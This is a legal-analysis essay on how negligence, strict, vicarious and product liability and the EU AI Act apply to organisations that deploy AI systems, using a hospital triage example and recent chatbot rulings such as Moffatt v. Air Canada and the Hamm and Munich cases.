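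Software also changes after the deployer has chosen it. A nurse who passed a careful check in January is much the same in March, but a provider can replace an AI system overnight. The hospital's tests of the old version may not show how well the new one works, so continuing to use it is like retaining a worker the hospital has never interviewed. Ordinary monitoring may be slow to reveal a problem. If an update raised the miss rate from 1.2% to 2%, the hospital should expect ten misses in the next 500 patients instead of six, but it would see ten or more about 8% of the time even at the old rate. Running the original test cases through the new version would be quicker, and would cost little if the hospital had kept them.

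A careless nurse harms patients at one hospital, whereas a flaw in widely sold software can harm people wherever it is used. If misses rose from 100 to 120 a year at each of 200 hospitals, any one hospital could attribute its rise to chance, but chance would not explain the combined increase of 4,000. What a deployer should have known therefore includes what other users have reported. The freight broker in *Montgomery* allegedly had such a warning in the haulier's poor safety rating.

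The provider holds much of the evidence. Selbst fears that corporate secrecy, the speed of AI development and differences between settings may stop courts from ever settling what counts as careful use. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would require producers to describe their products well enough for operators to choose and run them properly. If an airline buys an aircraft whose autopilot could cause a crash in rare conditions unless the pilot switches it off, the manufacturer must first tell the airline about the risk, and the airline must learn about it and train its pilots. The group also recommends that systems keep logs where appropriate. If a log is missing, the court should presume the facts the victim needed it to prove, unless the defendant can show otherwise.

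Herbosch would adjust the standard to what the deployer knew. A doctor who uses a simple classification tool and has full information about its limits should face something close to strict liability, while the owner of a self-driving car can't realistically understand all of its risks. On its own, this approach would reward a hospital for not asking about a system's limits. The "should have known" rule prevents that only if courts are willing to find that a careful hospital would have refused to buy the system without seeing its test results.

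The last difference is that software can't commit a tort, because a program owes nobody a duty of care. Iowa's requirement that the employee did wrong, read literally, would defeat every claim about the choice of an AI system. An ordinary negligence claim avoids this problem because it depends on whether a hospital, for example, was careless to buy or use an X-ray machine, not on whether the machine behaved wrongfully.

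A patient still needs to show more than a bad outcome. Herbosch gives the example of a chess program, which can make a good move and go on to lose the game. Similarly, the tool has not malfunctioned if it ranks a patient with a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious illness behind others at greater risk, and she turns out to be seriously ill.

### Section 831 and machines

German lawyers face the same difficulty, because section 831 covers harm done by another person. According to Mayrhofer, a business must in principle select, instruct and supervise AI systems with care, as it must with its staff. A German hospital would therefore owe this duty even if section 831 did not apply. Applying the section by analogy would mainly help the patient by reversing the burden of proof.

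Wilmer, in *KI-Haftungsfragen*, a set of German lecture slides on AI liability, calls the analogy to section 831 conceivable. He suggests asking whether the system carries less risk than a person would and whether the user followed technical standards. He sees more difficulty with section 278, the rule for contracts, because it makes a party liable for its helper's fault, and a machine can't be at fault. That objection has less force against section 831, which requires the helper to have caused the damage unlawfully but not necessarily carelessly.

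Mayrhofer notes that even with the analogy, German law would not impose strict or vicarious liability on the business. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to ease the burden of proof in AI cases across the EU, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### Autonomous agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. For example, OpenAI released one in July 2025 that could do a broad range of work on a computer without direct supervision. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital agent that schedules treatments and assigns operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies.

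A triage nurse can look at the patient, but if nobody reviews an agent's bookings, a court has no human decision close to the injury to examine. Herbosch argues that in such cases the focus shifts to the deployer's decision to use the agent, and then to its decision to keep using it. For agents, the negligence case may depend almost entirely on the choice to use them.

Some of the reassurance in the earlier literature also applies less to agents. Selbst wrote in 2020 that a person working with a decision tool would ignore a senseless instruction, and that a tool with one purpose would cause only the expected kind of harm. An agent that can read email, move appointments and order supplies has more than one purpose and acts without such a person. Herbosch's reply to Selbst also relied partly on systems doing specific tasks, and he accepts that his argument may weaken as agents become more autonomous.

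A deployer can limit this problem because it decides what the agent may do. Suppose the scheduling agent makes 5,000 changes to the operating list a year, and one change in 10,000 would delay an urgent patient at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. Having a nurse confirm every change would cost $2 each, or $10,000 a year. Even if alert fatigue meant the nurse caught only one dangerous change in ten, the check would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, so a hospital that left it out would be careless. The hospital might do better still by letting the agent reorder only routine operations.

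Abungu wants courts to treat physical injury from an agent's malfunction, misalignment or misuse as a foreseeable category of harm. He argues that developers chose to build systems that are hard to understand, and should not benefit when those systems behave unexpectedly. His proposal is about suits against developers, but some of the same reasoning applies to a hospital that chooses to buy an opaque agent and connect it to the operating list.

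In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer in private practice, considers whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Negligence law has never required people to eliminate risk, though, and the usual argument for strict liability is that harm remains even when everyone is careful.

### Which patients did the switch harm?

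A patient who proves that the hospital chose carelessly must still prove that the choice injured her. Suppose the managers bought the triage tool without checking its error rates, and the tool causes $100 of extra harm per patient. If it frees nursing time worth $150 a patient, a careful hospital would have checked and bought it anyway, so a claim based on the failure to check fails. If it frees time worth only $30, a careful hospital would have kept its nurses, and the patient can go on to argue that a nurse would have caught her illness.

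Whether she succeeds depends on how often the tool and the nurses miss the same patients. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the nurses would have been no more likely to miss the 120 ill patients the tool missed than any other ill patients. The nurses miss 1% of all patients, but only ill patients can be missed, so the relevant rate is the share of ill patients they miss. If 1,000 patients are seriously ill, that share is 10%, and the nurses would have caught 90% of the tool's 120 misses, or 108.

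On either figure, all 120 patients can show that a nurse would probably have caught their illness. All of them win, including the dozen or so whom the nurses would also have missed, because nobody can tell which ones they are. The hospital pays $6 million for a switch that added a net 20 misses and $1 million of harm. The amounts differ because, among the 1,000 ill patients, 88 whom the nurses would have missed got prompt care because of the tool. Those 88 have no claim, and the court gives the hospital no credit for helping them.

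If instead the nurses would have missed 100 of the same 120 patients the tool misses, each of the 120 has only a 17% chance of having been harmed by the switch. They all lose their lawsuits, and the hospital pays nothing for the same $1 million of extra harm.

The result changes abruptly between these cases. The table shows how it changes as the overlap grows, at $50,000 per miss. In every row, the switch adds 20 misses overall.

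| Patients both would miss | Harmed by the switch | Helped by the switch | Each plaintiff's chance of having been harmed | Damages if the court requires more than 50% | Damages in proportion to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 88 | 90% | $6 million | $5.4 million |
| 59 | 61 | 41 | 51% | $6 million | $3.05 million |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 50% | $0 | $3 million |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 17% | $0 | $1 million |

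The last column reflects the loss-of-chance doctrine, under which courts compensate a patient for the reduced probability of a good outcome. Herbosch thinks courts should extend the doctrine to AI, but notes that they apply it mainly in medical malpractice, so people injured by AI elsewhere would have trouble using it. The doctrine removes the sudden drop from $6 million to nothing. Where the errors fully overlap, the hospital pays for exactly the harm it added. In the other rows, it still pays several times the net harm because the calculation leaves out the patients the tool helped.

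The burden of proof matters as much as the overlap. If section 831 applied by analogy, the hospital could avoid liability by proving that a careful choice would not have prevented the injury. With complete overlap, there is an 83% chance that the nurses would have missed any given plaintiff. That is enough if the hospital only has to show that they more likely than not would have. Herbosch reports that some legal systems require close to 90%, and there the hospital would owe all 120 patients a total of $6 million.

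Courts would rarely decide real cases on these rates alone. An expert could use a record of what the patient told the desk to judge whether a competent nurse would have seen the danger. AI systems sometimes make obvious mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, and a man with crushing chest pain whom the tool sent to the waiting room could win his case however much the tool's misses overlapped with the nurses'. Patients with vague symptoms would depend on the statistics. A hospital could measure the overlap before switching by running the tool silently alongside its nurses for a few months and recording which patients each missed. This would be good evidence of care, but it would also give future plaintiffs the figure they need.

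### What a court would want to know

In an American case the patient's lawyers would have to draw the hospital's reasons out of its managers and files, while under a German-style presumption a hospital without good answers would lose. The questions would be much the same:

- What did you want the tool to do, and for which patients? Did the provider intend it for that use?
- Who or what would have done the job otherwise, and how often did they get it wrong?
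- Which error figures did you see before you bought it? Who produced them, and did they come from patients like yours?
- Did the tool do much worse for any group, and could you have left that group to your staff?
- Which other systems did you consider, and why did you reject them?
- What did you expect to save, and how did you weigh that against the extra misses?
- What could the system do without anyone's approval, and who had the authority to stop it?
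- When the provider changed the software, or other users reported problems, what did you check before you carried on?

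## What do harm-based rules ask of a deployer?

Under a harm-based rule, a patient's lawyers could skip most of those questions. The hospital would pay for her injury even if its managers had tested the triage tool, compared it with other tools and trained the nurses well.

Even under strict liability, the patient would still have to prove causation. The cause is plain when a blast breaks a window, but a triage tool doesn't make anyone ill, so she would have to show that the nurses would have caught her illness without it. If they would probably have missed it too, she would lose, at least where courts require better-than-even proof.

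### Software as an employee

An employer is liable for its employees' wrongs even if it chose them carefully. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for false statements its human writers publish, and he wants it to be liable in the same way when software writes them. Otherwise a business could escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

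The triage figures show how much liability a hospital could avoid this way. If 40 of the nurses' 100 yearly misses are careless, the hospital owes $2 million at $50,000 each. If it switches to the tool and nobody is liable for the tool's mistakes, it owes nothing, although the misses rise to 120. The hospital saves $200 a patient in damages by adopting a tool that does $100 a patient of extra harm. Only a claim that the hospital chose the tool carelessly could recover any of that money.

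Vicarious liability doesn't settle what counts as a wrong by software, however. The hospital pays for a nurse's mistake only if she was careless, so in this example 60 of the patients the nurses missed get nothing. Software can't be careless, so a court would need another test. It could make the hospital pay for all 120 of the tool's misses, which would come to $6 million, or only for those that would have been careless if a nurse had made them. If there were 50 of those, the hospital would owe $2.5 million.

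The narrower version is closer to ordinary vicarious liability. It fits Schneier's own example of a doctor who commits malpractice, a form of negligence, by giving dangerously wrong advice. It also resembles the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' idea of measuring a system first against human workers. A court would compare each recommendation with what a competent nurse would have done and ignore the hospital's reasons for buying the tool.

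Control is another difficulty, because a hospital directs its nurses' work but the provider trains and updates the software. This makes the software look more like an independent contractor, and a hirer usually isn't liable for a contractor's wrongs. In the recent chatbot cases, judges have avoided the problem by treating the software's words as the company's own.

### The airline and the clinic

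In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that would have cost 979.48 at the reduced rate. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him the difference of 650.88 dollars.

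The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a company failed to take reasonable care, though the ruling looks like liability without fault. Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot, so the tribunal didn't know how the airline had built or tested it. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care because the answer was wrong and Air Canada couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It applied a negligence rule but in practice judged only the chatbot's output, without considering whether using a chatbot for fare questions was sensible.

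Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, an argument it called "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot simply part of the website.

The Air Canada case is a weak guide to harder ones because the airline explained few of its arguments and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. If a company had records showing that its chatbot answered 99.9% of fare questions correctly, a tribunal would have to decide whether one wrong answer proves carelessness.

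The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, heard a fuller defence in May 2026 from Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The clinic's chatbot said yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither man had the specialist training, and two other titles that the chatbot gave them do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic and has published the judgment. The clinic argued that nobody could have foreseen the false answers, because a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate text.

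The judges held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct, because the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and could control it. The clinic showed that control after the complaint, when it stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a word filter. On this reasoning, it didn't matter whether the clinic could have foreseen the false answers.

The judges also considered what would follow if it did. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, healthcare calls for strict standards, and the filter was easy to add. The clinic should therefore have prevented the false answers before launch. This part of the judgment is choice-based, but it concerns how the clinic set up its chatbot, and the judges didn't question the decision to have one.

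The ease of the repair is weaker evidence than the court suggests. A falsehood is simple to block once it is known, but it can be hard to find in advance among everything a chatbot might get wrong. The court's argument works here because the question was so predictable. The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible for falsehoods that a user provokes with leading questions.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm and Air Canada cases as early signs that judges will hold chatbots to the same standards as other content on a company's website. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so its judgment could still change. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June.

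### Google's search summaries

In the Munich case, Google was a provider that also decided how to use the system it had built. Two linked publishing companies complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places with its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's shop with the German word for "scam", a term that Google's search box suggested, the summary began with "yes". It described the publishers as known for dubious business practices and connected them with unrelated firms. None of the pages it linked to made that connection.

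On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these statements or face fines of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. Under the German rule the court applied, anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference must stop it, even if they were not at fault. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the software had composed new claims, and Google had introduced the software and controlled its algorithms.

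Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the summary read as a complete statement with no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check it. A summary that people always had to check would also be much less useful than Google claimed.

The Munich court examined the output to decide whether Google had done wrong. It didn't ask how Google had tested the feature or whether launching it was reasonable. But it did consider whether people needed the feature, and this helped decide which rule applied. German courts are lenient with ordinary search engines because people could hardly use the internet without them. The Munich judges refused to extend this leniency to AI summaries, partly because users can do without them.

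The ruling is only an interim order to stop, and German law generally requires intent or negligence before a defendant must pay damages for the same kind of injury. The judges also left open whether Google's duty to check began only with a complaint. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a similar summary was still appearing on 10 February, so a later court could treat the case as one about an ignored warning.

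*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) argues that German courts are converging on the view that a company is liable for its generative system's output, citing rulings from Munich, Hamm, Hamburg and Frankfurt. The direction is clear, but the courts relied on different statutes, and the Frankfurt court accepted this liability only in principle. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

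The main practical objection is scale. Schneier estimates that Google's summaries contain errors 16,000 times a second, based on a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. This estimate is too high if some searches produce no summary, and he accepts that most of the errors are harmless. Even so, Google can't have a person check each summary, and if it were liable for every false and damaging one, it might withdraw useful answers along with bad ones. Schneier thinks it would be good if the company had to make such errors very rare.

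### Product liability falls mainly on the provider

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 expressly extends this liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. Earlier products remain covered by the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces.

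Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can consider how a system continues to learn after its sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The manufacturer has some defences. One is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. The court judges the product, so a deployer's reasons for using it are mostly irrelevant.

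A hospital that buys triage software and runs it unchanged is therefore not the usual defendant. A hospital becomes one if it develops the software for its own use, has someone build it, puts its own name on it, or substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control. Retraining a bought tool on data from the hospital's own patients could count as such a modification. If a defect and a hospital's carelessness together injure a patient, she can claim full compensation from the software's provider, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital.

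The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover Moffatt's overpaid fare or damage to the Munich publishers' reputation. It also gives little help when a sound product is used for something it wasn't meant for. Suppose a provider tests a triage tool on adults and clearly limits it to them, but a hospital uses it on children. The provider can argue that nothing is wrong with the product, and an injured child's family would have to bring a negligence claim against the hospital. The EU's AI Liability Directive would have made such a claim easier to prove, but it was abandoned.

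In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more reason to fight cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Because the proposal covers users, it would apply directly to deployers. But such a law might not be harm-based, because "misuse" suggests a judgement of conduct and serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind.

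Two bills from 2025 treat deployers differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, people injured by an AI system could bring product liability claims, and a deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers disclose enough about those systems. The doctors would still have to meet their ordinary standard of care, and an injured patient would have fewer parties to sue.

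### Section 520 and the value of an activity

American courts can also impose strict liability on someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts gives six factors for identifying one:

- The activity carries a high risk of harm.
- The harm is likely to be great.
- Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.
- The activity is not in common use.
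- The activity is inappropriate to the place.
- Its danger outweighs its value to the community.

The last two factors, location and value, involve judging the defendant's choice to carry on the activity. A store of explosives may be acceptable in open country and abnormally dangerous in a city, so the court has to consider whether the defendant should have kept explosives there. The Restatement's commentary illustrates value with a town that depends on making cement, where a court may regard the dusty works as normal.

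If the triage tool frees $150 of nursing time per patient, its value outweighs the $100 of harm it adds, which counts against strict liability. If it frees only $30, the factor supports strict liability, but a hospital that deployed the tool would already be negligent under the Hand formula. A court that relied on this factor alone would therefore impose strict liability mostly on deployers who would lose in negligence anyway. The factor covers the benefit to the whole community, which can differ from the benefit to one hospital. The court must also weigh it with the other five factors.

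*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, traces the effect of this change. William Prosser, who led the drafting of the Restatement (Second), invited courts to keep the negligence rule for risky activities they found valuable, and few activities have since qualified as abnormally dangerous. The Restatement (Third) no longer lists place and value as separate factors. It requires that an activity pose a highly significant risk even with reasonable care and that it not be in common use. According to the article, this revision changed the wording but had little effect on the results.

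In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026), business law professor Deven Desai thinks some AI could qualify for strict liability. He starts from an 1868 English case, in which the court held that anyone who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes does so at their own risk. A company that loses control of software it meant to confine to an isolated test environment looks similar. Desai acknowledges that AI's common use is an obstacle, but he argues that most people have no access to the kind of AI that runs out of control.

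His argument is much weaker for an ordinary deployer. A triage tool that does slightly worse than nurses is hardly comparable to dynamite, and such tools become harder to call uncommon as more hospitals use them. His argument would apply better to a firm that lets an agent act unsupervised on other people's computer networks.

### Replacing a person or supplementing one

*Just Strict Liability* proposes a different test, which doesn't depend on how dangerous the activity is. It holds that we owe it to one another to notice the people around us, understand their situation and adjust in time to avoid hurting them. Someone who hands this task to a thing that can't pay attention has wronged the people it injures, even if the choice was efficient and the risk low. On this view, blasters are strictly liable because lit dynamite cannot respond to a person in its path.

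For AI, the liability rule depends on whether the system supplements a person or replaces one. A court should apply negligence when a driver uses driver-assistance software, because the driver keeps control, and strict liability when a driverless car takes over the task. Similarly, a hospital would be judged under negligence if a nurse decided with the tool's advice, and under strict liability if the tool sorted patients alone. The court would consider whether the hospital gave up human control, but not whether that decision was wise.

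This gives victims of a reasonable deployment a remedy that Selbst expects negligence law to deny them. But it can also penalise an improvement. If a hospital replaced nurses who missed 100 patients a year with a tool that missed 80, it would become strictly liable even though the change made its patients safer. The article accepts that consequence because it treats the delegation itself as the wrong. Readers who think tort law should mainly reduce injuries will find this hard to accept.

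The line between replacing a person and supplementing one is also hard to draw. A hospital could keep a nurse at the desk to approve a thousand recommendations a shift and say that the tool only supplements her. To test that claim, a court would have to examine whether she had the time, information and authority to disagree, and so would again be judging how the hospital set up the work. Older machines raise a similar problem. Automatic lifts replaced attendants, yet American courts have generally not held building owners strictly liable for every lift injury.

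### Strict liability while AI is new

In *AI Malpractice*, published in the *DePaul Law Review*, Choi (2024) argued for strict liability on different grounds. He asked whether the law should treat AI modelers, the people who build the systems, like doctors, whom courts judge by the customary practice of their profession. Courts allow doctors this latitude because medicine requires judgement, carries a severe risk of bad outcomes and is essential. Choi argued that AI was not yet essential, so society would lose less if strict liability discouraged some of it. Once AI became part of ordinary life, he argued, courts should move to the malpractice standard where experts still had to use their judgement, and to ordinary reasonable care where they agreed on what good work required.

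The Munich court reasoned similarly two years later when it denied AI summaries the leniency that search engines enjoy. But whether AI is essential depends on the use. A search summary is a convenience, while a rural clinic with no doctor on site may come to depend on a diagnostic system. Extending Choi's argument to deployers would require courts to decide how badly people need the service for each use, which is close to the value question in section 520.

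A temporary rule also has drawbacks. Strict liability would be heaviest when deployers know least about a system's benefits, and it could discourage the trials that would reveal them. Companies would also have a reason to make their systems indispensable quickly, to reduce their liability. A patient injured in the first year could recover damages, while another injured by the same error ten years later might not, although neither had any say in how common the tool became.

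## How does the EU AI Act judge a use before any harm?

Most of the claims discussed so far began with someone who had suffered a loss, but the EU AI Act can be enforced before anyone has. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, an authority will be able to fine a hospital for breaking them in its use of a triage tool, even if the tool has never missed a patient.

### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, permits high-risk uses under conditions, requires openness about some others, and adds almost no duties for the rest.

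Article 5 now bans nine kinds of practice. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person's character. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under an EU safety law listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices meet this test. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

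Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. A deployer must tell people when it uses emotion recognition on them, and must disclose deepfakes. These duties do not require the content to be correct, so Air Canada could have told Jake Moffatt that he was talking to software and still misinformed him about his fare.

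A spam filter or a video game falls into none of these groups. Its deployer still has one duty under Article 4, which applies to every professional user of AI. It must support its staff's "AI literacy", meaning their ability to use AI with an understanding of its risks. The Act originally required deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, now requires them to take measures to support literacy, but not to ensure any particular level of it.

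### The purpose decides the level

The same software can fall into different groups depending on whom it is used on. A call centre that uses a program to infer emotions from its employees' voices breaks Article 5. If it uses the program on its callers, the use is high-risk but permitted, and the call centre must tell them that it is in use.

The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which was open for comment until July 2026, gives a medical example. A public authority may use AI to invite people to preventive screening, such as mammograms. If the system also assesses their eligibility, it is high-risk because it controls access to a health service. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care can fall outside that category. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how regulators are likely to read the law.

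According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the purpose that the provider specifies. A hospital can't lower a triage tool's risk classification by understating how it uses the tool. But if it starts triaging patients with a general-purpose chatbot, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and Article 25 treats the hospital as its provider. The hospital must then manage the system's risks, document its design and have it assessed, which few hospitals could do for a chatbot that another company built.

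Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must help by supplying documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If a hospital ignores such a term from a chatbot company, it takes on a provider's responsibilities, but the company doesn't have to give it the information a provider would have.

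### Classifying the triage tool

The hypothetical triage tool is an AI system under the Act if it infers its recommendations from what patients tell the desk. Software that applies a few fixed rules written by nurses might not be. None of the nine bans covers triage, so the next step is to check Annex III, which lists systems for triaging emergency patients in point 5(d).

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on this entry list a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it performs no clinical assessment. The draft excludes tools that manage medical appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls.

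A provider can still argue for an exemption under Article 6(3), which covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
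- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that types up a paramedic's handwritten notes could qualify, but the triage tool could not, because it decides who sees a doctor first. Having a nurse approve each recommendation would not help the provider much. Osborne Clarke points out that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding it doesn't remove a system from that category.

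The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically using their personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour. A tool that estimates how ill a patient is appears to do this, so its provider would probably lose the exemption even if the tool only prepared a summary for the nurse.

Providers assess for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but the Parliament and Council kept it in a simpler form, according to Cooley (2026). Without registration, perhaps nobody outside the company would know that it had classified its own product as exempt.

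The last step is to check whether the tool is also a medical device. It probably is if it gives clinical guidance about individual patients. In that case, Osborne Clarke expects both the medical device rules and the Annex III rules to apply.

Classifying uses by category can miss dangerous ones. Abungu's hypothetical hospital agent, which moves a cardiac patient down the operating list, does not sort emergency arrivals, and it resembles the appointment tools that the draft excludes. If the agent is not a medical device either, it may fall outside the high-risk group even though one mistake could kill a patient.

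### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page contains the main duties of deployers. A hospital that uses the triage tool must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions
- assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose
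- monitor the tool, and report serious incidents immediately to the provider and the authorities
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell patients that it uses the tool in decisions about them

A public hospital must also check that the provider has registered the tool, and may not use it if it is unregistered. An employer that uses a high-risk system on its workers must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

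Several of these duties address operational failures. The hospital that changed its intake form in March without testing the tool against it probably broke the duty on input data. If a provider's update had raised the miss rate instead, the hospital would have had to notice through monitoring. Once it had reason to think that the tool might present a risk even when staff followed the instructions, it would have had to suspend use and tell the regulator and the provider or distributor. The Act takes this meaning of risk from EU product law, where it covers danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The duty to suspend is therefore one of the few points at which an authority could decide that a hospital should have stopped using a permitted system.

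The duty to inform patients helps those who would otherwise never learn that software had ranked them. Article 86 also lets a person demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. The logs are less dependable, because if a patient sues after a year, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted them.

### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights

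Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital must assess the triage tool, but a private firm that screens job applicants with AI usually has no such duty, even though the Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk.

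The hospital has to describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool will affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it, and what the hospital will do if harm occurs. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces most of the Act. A careful assessment should reveal that the tool misses far more patients who speak little English. The 2026 amendments let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect bias, but don't require anyone to look for bias.

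Article 27 does not require the hospital to compare the tool with its nurses, and the hospital can start using it without the regulator's approval. The amendments also let deployers refer to parts of a data protection assessment they have already done, and instruct the Commission's AI Office to produce a standard questionnaire. This saves work, but a hospital could complete the questionnaire without considering whether it should use the tool.

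### Fines

Under Article 99, a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for using a banned practice, up to €15 million or 3% for breaching Article 26 or Article 50, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information.

The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower one. A hospital group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for breaking its Article 26 duties, and a small clinic with a turnover of €20 million at most €600,000. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, except for banned practices.

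Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, so the penalty for skipping the assessment it requires depends mostly on national law. Member states also decide how far regulators may fine public bodies. A public hospital could therefore have more duties than a private one but, in some countries, face no fine for breaking them.

A company can face any of these fines even if it harmed no one, but harm affects the amount. When setting a fine, the regulator must consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. If two hospitals assign untrained staff to oversee the same tool, both have broken Article 26, but the one whose patients were injured can expect a larger fine.

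### Is a ban a judgement of the choice?

The Act's bans judge the choice to use AI more directly than its other rules do. An employer that monitors its staff's emotions can't defend itself by showing that the monitoring raised productivity or that nobody minded. But the ban applies to the practice as a whole, whatever an individual employer's reasons.

Two of the Act's bans depend on consequences. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. If a lender's system pushes people in financial distress into ruinous loans, the lender can break the ban without having meant to exploit them. If the same system persuades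 them to buy a slightly more expensive current account, the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply. Because likely harm is enough, the regulator can act before anyone is hurt, but it then has to predict whether significant harm is reasonably likely.

The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapping victim. Each decision to use it under an exception must be reviewed. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), police must weigh the harm "if the system were not used" against the consequences for everyone's rights. A judge or an independent authority must approve the use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the results.

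That is close to a pure choice-based standard, because it compares the use with an alternative and does not require harm. If triage worked the same way, the hospital would have to show an independent body what would happen to its patients without the tool. The Act requires nothing like this of hospitals, and requiring it for every high-risk system would create an enormous number of applications.

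### The new ban on intimate imagery

The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The Commission had not proposed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces it to the positions that the Council and Parliament adopted in March.

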